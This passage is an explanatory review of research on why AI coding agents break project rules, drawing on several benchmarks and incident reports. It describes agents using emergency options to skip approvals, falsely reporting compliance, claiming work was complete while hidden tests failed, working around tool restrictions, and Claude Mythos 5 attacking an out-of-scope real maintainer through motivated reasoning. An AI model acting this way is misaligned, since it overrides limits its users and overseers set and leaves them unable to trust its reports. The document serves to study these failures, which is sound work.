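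The table leaves out the reminder, which mostly had less effect than the quotation. The feedback rows include runs that had complied without help.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose, after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
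| Verify, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse, after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of a few points means nothing.

For disclosure, the missing text was clearly a large part of the problem. Quoting the rule doubled Sonnet's compliance, while the reminder, which only pointed to the policy, had no effect on it. DeepSeek didn't respond to the quotation. Some of the remaining failures were disclosures in which GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes credited their work to Claude, which Yang and colleagues counted as a violation. Those agents also needed to be told which model they were, and the researchers suggest that the harness could insert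 this automatically.

For verification, by contrast, quoting the rule made no real difference to any of the agents, but a single round of feedback brought all four to at least 90%. The paper's figures don't support the claim in its introduction that reminders and quotations also produced this improvement. Quotation and feedback both gave the agent the text of the rule, but the feedback also arrived after the work was finished, told the agent that it had broken the rule, and asked for a specific correction. An automatic check that returns an error message does much the same, which may be part of the reason ContextCov's checks worked better than AGENTS.md alone.

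Supplying the text did very little to make agents follow the rule to refuse to contribute. A run counted as compliant only if the agent declined to contribute and gave the project's policy as its reason. With the ban in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 did this in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. Even when the feedback quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its work, Sonnet withdrew in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Obeying this rule means not doing what the user asked, so ignorance of the rule was evidently not the obstacle.

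The results look similar for the rule to hand work over to a human, but there is less evidence. The agents complied in none of 37 unaided runs. Yang and colleagues write that compliance stayed at zero under every condition, but their results table lists the reminder and the quotation as "not estimable" for this rule. After feedback, DeepSeek handed the work over in three of nine runs, while the other three agents still did the step reserved for a human.

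## Why agents break rules they have read

Yang and colleagues copied projects' rules into AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, and agents still broke many of them. Awkward phrasing, such as an unnecessary "if", explains some such violations, but agents also break plainly worded rules. A rule may go against what the model usually does, or the agent may skip it partway through a long job. It may conflict with another rule, or its wording may not match what its author meant. The project's existing code may also contradict it.

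### Rules that go against the model's habits

Huang and colleagues separately scored rules that go against models' default behaviour. To identify these rules, they ran the tasks in *Harness-IF* on nine models with each rule withheld. A rule was labelled as going against the default if at least five models did something it forbids or left out something it requires. This test determined the labels for fewer than half of the rules in their library. The other labels come from earlier annotations or have no recorded source.

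Twelve models then attempted each of 60 coding tasks three times. Every task came with 25 to 35 rules, and the researchers scored only those the agent had occasion to follow, which came to 256 different rules in all. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | All rules | Rules that go against defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
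| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that go against defaults than on all rules. These gaps understate the difference between rules that go against defaults and rules that don't, because the first column includes the rules in the second, which account for just over half of the verdicts. If we separate the two groups, agents followed roughly 72% of the rules that go against defaults and 84% of the rest.

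The difference in scores doesn't prove that habit pulls an agent away from a rule. Suppose an agent overlooks one rule in ten, whatever the rule requires. It will probably still write a test for each new route if it overlooks the rule to do so, because that is its default, but if it overlooks "count requests per customer key", it will probably count by network address. The scores would therefore differ even if the agent overlooked conventional and unconventional rules equally often. In either case, a team should expect most violations where its rules depart from common practice, so those rules most need an automatic check.

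In *Harness-IF*, agents broke rules that require an action or set a minimum only slightly more often than rules that forbid something or set a maximum (23.8% versus 20.8%). Failures of the first kind, omissions, made up 77.1% of the total, largely because most of the rules were of that kind.

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) found a wider gap between types of rule. It tested agents on 358 repository tasks with about eight constraints each, and averaged the results over 14 combinations of model and harness. Agents met 66.6% of constraints on how much to change, 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. An agent can often stay within a limit on changes by doing less, but to follow workflow and reporting rules it has to remember extra steps, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or listing the commands it ran.

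The exact percentages in *Harness-IF* deserve little trust. A language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of them again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both gave a clear answer, a kappa of 0.163 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The direction of the result is more reliable. Among the 5,013 verdicts that programs decided without a model, all 12 tested models again did worse on rules that go against defaults, by an average of 13.1 points, though this group contains a different mix of rules.

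### Omissions partway through a job

Many developers suspect that agents miss rules because a context file is too long or badly arranged. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two web projects. The context file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, much like the rule in the four-style experiment. Without that instruction, agents never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions. McMillan varied four things:

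- the length of the context file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the rule, from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file
- the number of context files, from one to four
- whether AGENTS.md contained a contradictory rule against comments inside functions

File length, position, number of files, and contradiction had no detectable effect. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60.0% of functions with the 25-line file and 64.0% with the 500-line file. The data fit the hypothesis of no effect about 10 times better than the alternative for length and about 19 times better for contradiction. For position and number of files, McMillan can only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points.

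So surrounding text doesn't seem to make a rule easier to miss, at least in files of up to 500 lines. This is some evidence against the advice to keep context files short, but McMillan scored only one rule, and an agent that follows one rule in a long file may not follow all the others.

Compliance did depend on how much code the agent had already written. Each additional function lowered the odds of following the rule by about 5.6%. The odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, so 90% compliance means odds of 9 to 1. If the decline were steady, ten more functions would lower those odds to 9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06 to 1, or about 83.5% compliance.

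The decline varied by task and by type of file. When the agents built a login system, compliance dipped and recovered, with no overall trend. When they built an analytics dashboard, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 17%. In the dashboard's components, the small reusable parts of a page, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 66% among the next twelve and 14% after that. In the dashboard's files that defined whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout.

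Forgetting alone doesn't explain the omissions. In sessions with an omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, but agents still added it to 55% of the functions after the first omission. In the 112 sessions where the agent mentioned the instruction, it still left the comment out of 28% of the relevant functions. Agents may treat small components as too minor to label, but McMillan didn't test any explanation.

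Occasional omissions add up over a long job. McMillan's figures imply that at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, which averaged 15 to 18 functions, had no omissions.

McMillan noticed the decline only after looking at the data, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the 5.6% figure. Another experiment suggests that a long session alone does not make an agent drop a rule. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) stated sixteen requirements once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every requirement to the end, about 140,000 tokens later, without rereading them. Seven trials is a small sample, but the result is consistent with McMillan's evidence that the type of code matters as well as the amount.

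### Rules that pull against each other

An agent can also break one rule because it is following another. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the rules file that lowered Codex's score by a third contained two lines that conflicted on some tasks. Sandeep Dhuri, who wrote the file and ran the study, hadn't planned the conflict.

One line in the file required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. The other required any request handler "that can be retried" to be idempotent, meaning that processing the same request twice has the same effect as processing it once. To recognise a repeat, the handler had to require a unique key from the caller. The file gave webhooks and payment calls as examples, but these tasks didn't specify such keys.

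Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode largely kept to the task, and their scores on the hidden tests barely changed. Codex applied the idempotency rule to routes that the task hadn't mentioned. Its new code rejected requests without a key, and the hidden tests never sent a key, so its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of about the same length, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop.

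Codex's reading of the file was reasonable, because almost any request can be retried and another line required agents to resolve ambiguity by choosing "the strictest reading consistent with the task". Dhuri calls the reading "defensible from the file's text", and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own view of what the idempotency line covers. Each agent ran each task once, so we can't tell how often Codex would make the same choice, or whether the other three would ever make it.

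Codex also had no way to discover the problem. It wrote tests for the behaviour it had chosen, and they passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was complete while more than half of the hidden tests failed. (Those steps come from only four projects, because later steps inherited the first one's mistake.)

Some rules contradict each other, so an agent cannot follow both. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team whose first rule required agents to release every object of a certain kind, such as an open file, automatically after use. The team's eighth rule forbade them to release one such object, a network client that came from a shared factory. A reviewer noticed the contradiction, and the team narrowed the first rule. Lists that grow by one rule after each mistake are prone to such contradictions, because whoever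 adds a rule is thinking about the latest mistake rather than the earlier rules.

Agents given two contradictory rules must break one of them, but McMillan measured compliance with only one. Agents added the required comment to 63.7% of functions without the contradictory rule and 64.1% with it. These similar rates don't show that the conflict was harmless, because every comment added under the contradictory rule broke its ban on comments inside functions.

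When two rules conflict, their placement may affect which one an agent breaks. *Harness-IF* reports a small pilot on such conflicts, in which agents most often broke the rules in skill descriptions. Yet in the main experiment, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The rules in the two places were different, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of placement. Still, agents may break a rule they usually follow when another file contradicts it.

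The API team could easily write rules that conflict. Suppose AGENTS.md contains both "Change only what the task requires" and "Every route you edit must return errors through `api_error()`." An agent that adds a rate limit to forty old routes has to edit all of them. It must then either break the first rule by rewriting their error handling or break the second by leaving it alone. The team can prevent this by stating which rule takes priority or by limiting the second rule to new routes.

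### When the text isn't what the team meant

Even without a conflict, an agent can follow a rule's text and break the rule its author intended. The API team wrote its guideline about `throttle.py` and customer keys so that no customer could crowd out the others and the count would hold across all four servers. Here is how the text and the purpose come apart:

| Task | What the text leads to | What the team wants |
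|---|---|---|
| Limit attempts to sign up | New visitors have no customer key, so the agent counts them all under the same blank key, and one visitor can lock out everyone else | A separate count for each network address |
| Limit the whole API | The agent also limits the company's own monitoring service | No limit on the monitoring service |
| Limit the size of uploaded files | The agent forces a size check into a module that counts requests | An ordinary size check |
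| Stop one customer from slowing the service with a few huge searches | The agent counts requests, and the customer stays under the limit | A limit based on how much work each search takes |

A script that checks whether new limits use `throttle.py` and customer keys would pass the first solution, which is a bug. If an agent counted sign-up attempts by network address, as the team would want, the script would report a violation. Studies that measure compliance against a rule's text can therefore count bugs as successes and correct solutions as failures, probably most often for guidelines that need judgement.

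Stating the purpose would help with some of these cases. An agent told that "no customer should be able to crowd out the others" has a reason to avoid a shared blank key and to notice the resource-intensive searches. That purpose doesn't cover how to treat the monitoring service, which is a separate decision.

Agents don't reliably correct a bad rule in light of its likely purpose. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a project whose code followed good practice, along with a written standard that required something worse, such as dividing sums of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In ten trials, the agents never chose the better form. They chose it 33% of the time with no written standard, and 100% of the time with a standard that matched the code. The agents weren't wrong to obey an explicit instruction, but the team would have got better code by deleting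 the document.

A rule can stop serving its purpose even if no one edits it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give the example "Use print() for progress messages". Whoever wrote this command may only have been describing how the code worked at the time. If the team later switches to a logging library, the text still requires `print()`, even though following the intended rule ("do it the way we do it") would now mean using the library.

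Ordinary tests seldom reveal whether an agent followed a project's rules. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) checked agents' patches against both a benchmark's tests and the project's design constraints, including security checks and error handling. The two results were almost unrelated (Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, was at most about 0.12). Many patches passed the tests but broke a constraint.

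One remedy is to record each misreading as a test. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) considers patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a rule that only an expert in the field would recognise. It recommends storing the rejected patch's failing case with the rule it violated. The API team could add a test in which one visitor without a key uses up the limit and a second visitor must still get through. That test would catch this misreading every time, but the team can't write a test for a misreading until someone notices it.

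### Existing code as a competing example

An agent also takes cues from a project's existing code, which may contradict a guideline. Suppose the API team adopted its guideline last month, and most routes still have their own counters, which track network addresses. An agent adding a limit to another route will see several examples of the old design.

Agents copy existing code even when it differs from what they would choose by default. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web API and picked six design choices with two acceptable answers each, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to copy, four agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite choices, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs.

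Nearby code mattered far more than code elsewhere. The agents had to add a route for tasks to a codebase that already had three routes for tasks and three for projects. They copied the less common design in 347 of 360 runs when only the task routes used it, but in just 13 when only the project routes did. In 22 transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 discussed the conflicting format in the project routes but still followed the task routes.

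The researchers then set all six routes against the design they wanted and tried different kinds of guidance on two agents:

| Guidance in the task description | Runs that used the wanted design and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the wanted design | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The code example got GPT-6 Sol to return identifiers as text every time but never worked for Sonnet 4.6, presumably because six other examples contradicted it. A written rule worked as well in the context file as in the task description. In four open-source projects, such a rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

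Agents often follow a written rule over code that contradicts it, even when the rule doesn't mention priority. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file required one convention and the code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. In the main comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed the written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials.

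Existing code is therefore unlikely to make a current agent break a specific rule that the harness has loaded. It does the most harm when the rule is missing or exists only as an example. It may also do harm when a guideline is vague, but these three experiments didn't test that, because every choice in them could be settled by one line of text. An agent told to "keep route handlers simple" has to decide what counts as simple, and the obvious comparison is with the neighbouring handlers.

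Agents can also break a project by following its context file over its code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the context file, removing a median of 198 lines, and in 17 of those runs the project's original tests then failed. Xu and Wu prevented this by adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to report the conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, up from 4.2%, and all the tests passed.

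Xu and Wu call the context files in these projects stale, but nothing in the projects showed the agents whether the files or the code were older. The same conflict would arise if a team had just adopted a new guideline and hadn't yet converted its code. In that case, the sentence would make agents reproduce the old design. The sentence suits a team that neglects its context file, but the API team, midway through its change, would be better off with a rule that takes priority over the existing code.

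Xu and Wu think agents favour the context file over code because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority. Their results fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because the sentence that reversed the outcome was itself an instruction. A better test would put the same rule in the context file in one run and in a document the agent opens with a tool in another.

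### Keeping a whole list of rules

Claude Opus 4.7 followed rules about 86% of the time overall in *Harness-IF*. An agent that follows each of 20 rules 86% of the time would follow all 20 in about 5% of tasks (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049), if its failures are independent, as the earlier calculation for 80 rules assumed. It would break an average of 2.8 rules per task.

It is doubtful, though, that the failures are independent, and without independence the same 86% average is compatible with very different rates of following the whole list. If all the failures fell in the same tasks, the agent would follow the whole list 86% of the time. If it always followed 17 of the rules and almost never followed the other three, the average would be about the same, but it would hardly ever follow the whole list.

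One mistake can break many rules at once, and Huang and colleagues had to merge failures that all came from the same missing file. But for most of the rules that Voria and colleagues measured in real commits, agents either always followed the rule or never did. Two contradictory rules are an extreme case, since an agent that follows one must break the other.

In *ANCHOR*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of individual constraints, with an average of 7.9 constraints per task. Treating the constraints as independent gives a rough prediction of perfect scores on about 6% of tasks (0.701^7.9). The agent got perfect scores on 19.0%, even though they also required meeting extra conditions on the constraints' order and priority.

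Clustered failures probably explain some of the difference, but lists of unequal length would also produce one. If half the tasks had four constraints and half had twelve, independent failures would leave about 13% of tasks with perfect scores, because short lists are much easier to complete. The agent also couldn't have scored perfectly on every task. Five engineers reviewed a sample of the constraints and rated only 94% feasible, and the scoring counted a broken low-priority constraint as a failure even when the agent was right to break it for a more important one.

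Which rules the agent breaks matters more to the API team than the average. If three of its 20 rules account for most of the violations, the team can rewrite those three or turn them into automatic checks. Deleting the other 17 would do little for compliance.

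## What agents do when a rule stands in the way of the task

In most of the experiments so far, an agent could finish its task and follow the rules, but sometimes it can't do both. Suppose the API team's guidelines say that any change to `throttle.py` needs approval from the engineer who looks after the login page. A developer tells the agent to get rate limiting into production by morning, then goes home. The code passes its tests, but the engineer is asleep. The deployment tool has an emergency option that skips the approval, but the guidelines reserve it for outages. The agent can stop and report that the change is waiting for approval, or use the emergency option and finish.

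When an agent has read a clear rule that stands in the way of its task, more context or better wording may not help. Agents never followed the rule to hand work over to a human without help, but most of them hadn't read it. Other experiments made sure that the agent had read the rule.

### How training could favour finishing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the grader checks only whether the task is done, an attempt that breaks a rule to finish gets full marks, while one that stops to obey the rule scores no better than a failed attempt.

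A penalty for violations helps only if it is large enough. Suppose finishing the task by breaking a rule earns 1 point and stopping earns 0, and the grader catches one violation in ten and deducts 5 points for it. Breaking the rule still earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, so training favours it. The developer would have to raise the penalty above 10 points, catch more violations, or give credit for stopping and reporting. Even a perfect grader might not be enough if nearly all the training tasks are solvable. Carrying on after a setback is usually right in such tasks, so the model could learn to carry on even when it should stop.

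This account of the incentives is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains real violations. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points to an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve their tasks. The benchmark included tasks that no model had solved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a different incident from the same month. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish. They call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they didn't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

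Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning after similar incidents and had resumed most of it by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause doesn't show that training caused the incidents. The company may mainly have wanted to prevent accidents during training, since the environments that stayed closed were waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

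### The same rule from a document and from the user

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents finish a job or follow the rules when they can't do both. It uses seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a public university, with internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary job and leaves. The job involves something the agent must not touch, such as a payment that lacks a signature, another team's running program, or a production release awaiting approval. The agent can do part of the job within the rules, but it can finish only by breaking one. The approvers are away and the agent can't message them, so the only way to comply is to stop before finishing and report back.

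Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the second, the user stated the same rule in the request. The third had no rule, to check that agents would take the action when nothing forbade it. They did so in 64% to 94% of runs, depending on the model.

The researchers also varied how hard the harness pushed the agent to finish. In the persistent runs, the harness kept its standard instructions about completing the work, added a sentence to the request telling the agent not to stop until the job was "fully done", and sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The other runs had none of these features. Programs scored the violations from the tools' logs and the final state of the system, so the results, unlike most of the verdicts in *Harness-IF*, don't depend on a model's judgement.

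Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs in total. The table shows how often six of the models broke the rule, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Rule in a document | Rule in a document, persistent | Rule from the user | Rule from the user, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
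| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2% | 13.9% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence added 11.4 points to the violation rate for rules in documents. Moving the rule into the user's request had a much larger effect, cutting violations in the persistent runs by about four fifths. Persistence did the most harm when the violation meant using an emergency path, like the API team's emergency option, to skip an approval or review. In those cases, it raised the violation rate for document rules from 28.6% to 50.9%. With the same rules in the user's request, the rate rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

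In 98.3% of the persistent runs that violated a document rule, the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of 98 of these transcripts and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

But an agent can write a rule down and still break it by accident. Sonnet 5.5 examined 178 violations from both versions, and in 37 of them the agent broke the rule while running a test or by mistake. In the document version, the agent also had to combine a general rule with something on a tool's screen, such as a missing signature, whereas the user's version named the items the rule covered. Some of the gap between the versions may therefore come from agents that knew the rule but didn't see that it applied.

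Agents most often broke a rule by trying an exception option after the normal path had failed, which accounted for 52 of the 178 violations. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign using an authorised person's name, the tool refused, and the agent stopped and reported the problem. After the harness sent it back to work twice, it noted that the exception option was only for payments the bank had returned. It then used the option anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule, the same model followed it through all six reminders to keep working.

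In 83% of the sampled violations, the agent gave the user's goal as a reason. In 30% it argued that an exception applied, and in 20% it assumed that the tool would block anything improper. That last assumption matters to teams that rely on programs to enforce rules, since an agent may treat any command that goes through as permitted.

An agent's final report does not reliably reveal such violations. The agents falsely reported compliance after 60 of the 178 violations and openly disclosed 67. In most of the rest, they described what they had done without calling it a violation.

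Lee and colleagues didn't test context files, which fall somewhere between a document and a request because the project's maintainers write them but the harness delivers them as instructions. The study's results fit Xu and Wu's suspicion that agents give less priority to text that arrives as tool output. Moving the approval rule from the wiki to AGENTS.md should therefore help, and repeating it in the request would probably help more.

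Changing the file may not be enough, though. When Yang and colleagues quoted a ban on AI contributions in AGENTS.md, agents almost never obeyed it. Who stated the rule may explain the difference between the two results. The ban came from someone other than the user, whereas in the user's version of *Unfinished-Bench*, the same person set the task and the limit, so an agent that stopped was still following its user.

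### Pushing the agent, and questioning it

According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier ODCV-Bench (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents break rules to meet a conflicting performance target. In all 40 of its scenarios, the rules are in the system prompt, so the benchmark can't show what agents do when they have to find a rule in a document.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, a smaller study by the *Unfinished-Bench* team, also looked at the user's behaviour. Its three tasks were to shrink a data store full of records under a legal hold, release software without the required approval token, and send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the company couldn't share. Adding the persistent harness doubled the violation rate across four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The only commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1%.

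The researchers then kept the persistent harness and added a simulated user who replied whenever the agent completed a step or tried to stop. For the three open models, the violation rates were:

| Condition | Violations |
|---|---|
| No user, ordinary harness | 38.9% |
| No user, persistent harness | 68.8% |
| User who says they trust the agent and tells it to keep going | 65.3% |
| User who asks whether the agent is confident in its last action, and why | 41.7% |

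The questioning user supplied no facts about the task and didn't mention the rule, yet violations fell almost to the level seen with the ordinary harness. This counts as a change of wording under the stranger's test, and the effect is large for a wording change. The question may work by making the agent give its reasons before continuing.

A standing instruction can have part of the same effect without a user's involvement. The researchers told agents to keep a file of what they were doing, why, and which document or tool result each decision relied on. The violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models tested. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes every time, but its violation rate stayed at 54.2%.

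The study used only three tasks and scripted users, so it provides little evidence of how large these effects would be in a real project. The persistence in the study also came from the harness, and the researchers don't claim that persistence from training works the same way.

### Correct facts and unchanged conduct

Real systems have produced similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. These included submitting a sensitive form when it should not have, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. These are examples, so they don't show how often Claude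 stops at a restriction.

The incident AISI investigated was more serious. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

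Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, learning that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested that by replaying the session in a simulation. The session had been compacted, so they could edit the summary from which the model continued. They made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

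The facts changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. When the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to usually answer that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task instead, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. This prevented most of the attacks, whereas sixteen earlier edits about the target had no measurable effect. The model still continued in 3 of 25 samples, which is far too often for an action that must never happen.

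The case for supplying information assumes that an agent with the right facts will act on them. Mythos 5 had the facts but could reason from them correctly only when someone asked. So a developer who quizzes an agent about a rule may learn little about what it will do. For example, the API team's agent could correctly answer that the login engineer hasn't approved the change and still deploy it.

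The setting was extreme because the task itself was to break into something. The corrections also appeared in a summary, whereas developers would usually put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. Given the results of *Unfinished-Bench*, the same facts may well have more effect there. The finding extends beyond Mythos 5, though. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

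### How much depends on the model

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack an out-of-scope target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to one in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

A low rate doesn't always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5, which attempted delivery 1% of the time, mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. In the API project, an agent held back by practical obstacles would behave well only until it found the emergency option.

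Models from the same company can also differ widely. In the same test, the five Anthropic models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 60% for Mythos 5, and the three OpenAI models ranged from 0% to 32%.

When a rule stands in the way of a task, the choice of model could easily matter more than anything a team writes in AGENTS.md. In *Unfinished-Bench*, with the persistent harness and the rule in a document, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0%. Moving the rule to the user's request lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate to 15.5%, still much higher than GLM 5.3's rate with the rule in a document.

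Some of the apparent differences between models may arise because some models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in AISI's simulations, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers and users intend). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

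### Three explanations

An agent that breaks a rule it understood might be too persistent, wrongly believe it is being tested, or give the rule little weight. These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters how well each fits the evidence.

*Over-persistence* contributes, since urging agents to finish raised violations in both studies that varied it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the harness had sent the agent back to work, so a few words at the start can be enough to cause a violation. But persistence from the harness can't explain most violations of document rules, because agents broke those rules in 32.2% of runs without it, about three quarters of the rate with it. Any tendency to persist that comes from training would be present in both conditions, so these experiments can't separate it from the other explanations.

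In some incidents, the agent acted on a mistaken but reasonable belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually connected. An agent can also be mistaken about permission. According to SecurityWeek, the model in one of these incidents never reasoned that it was in a simulation, but 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise. A coding agent could similarly assume that a developer who wants a release by morning has already cleared it with the login engineer.

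The AISI replay suggests that Mythos 5 was not sincerely mistaken when it claimed that the maintainer was simulated. Correcting the belief left the attacks unchanged, and the model made the claim more often as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support it. Its most common argument was that the project's CLAUDE.md file showed that the maintainer was an AI agent planted as a target, but hundreds of ordinary projects have such a file. All the invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued favoured carrying on, and they conclude that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". On that view, the wish to finish produced the belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to motivated reasoning, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

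The idea that agents give the rule little weight fits both the large difference between rules stated in documents and rules stated by the user, and the drop in attacks after a direct instruction. It also seems the best single explanation for *Unfinished-Bench*, where agents often wrote the rule down, weighed it against the user's goal and chose the goal. However, the user's version also made it clearer which items the rule covered, so low weight may not explain the whole difference.

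Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could distinguish persistence from giving the rule little weight by offering a slower route that obeys the rule, such as an approver who answers after an hour. An agent that breaks the rule only to finish the task should wait, while one that gives the rule little weight will still use the emergency option. Researchers could also test whether a belief is a cause or an excuse by recording what the agent believes about its situation before and after it meets the obstacle. They could measure the effect of the rule's source alone by having the document name the protected item as plainly as the user does.

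Agents may break rules because training rewarded them for finishing tasks. Only a model's developer could easily test this explanation, by training two copies of the model on the same tasks, some of them impossible within the rules, and giving only one copy full credit for stopping and reporting. If that copy later broke fewer rules in unfamiliar projects, rewards for finishing would be a likely cause of the violations. The developer could then address the violations by changing those rewards, which users cannot do through a context file.
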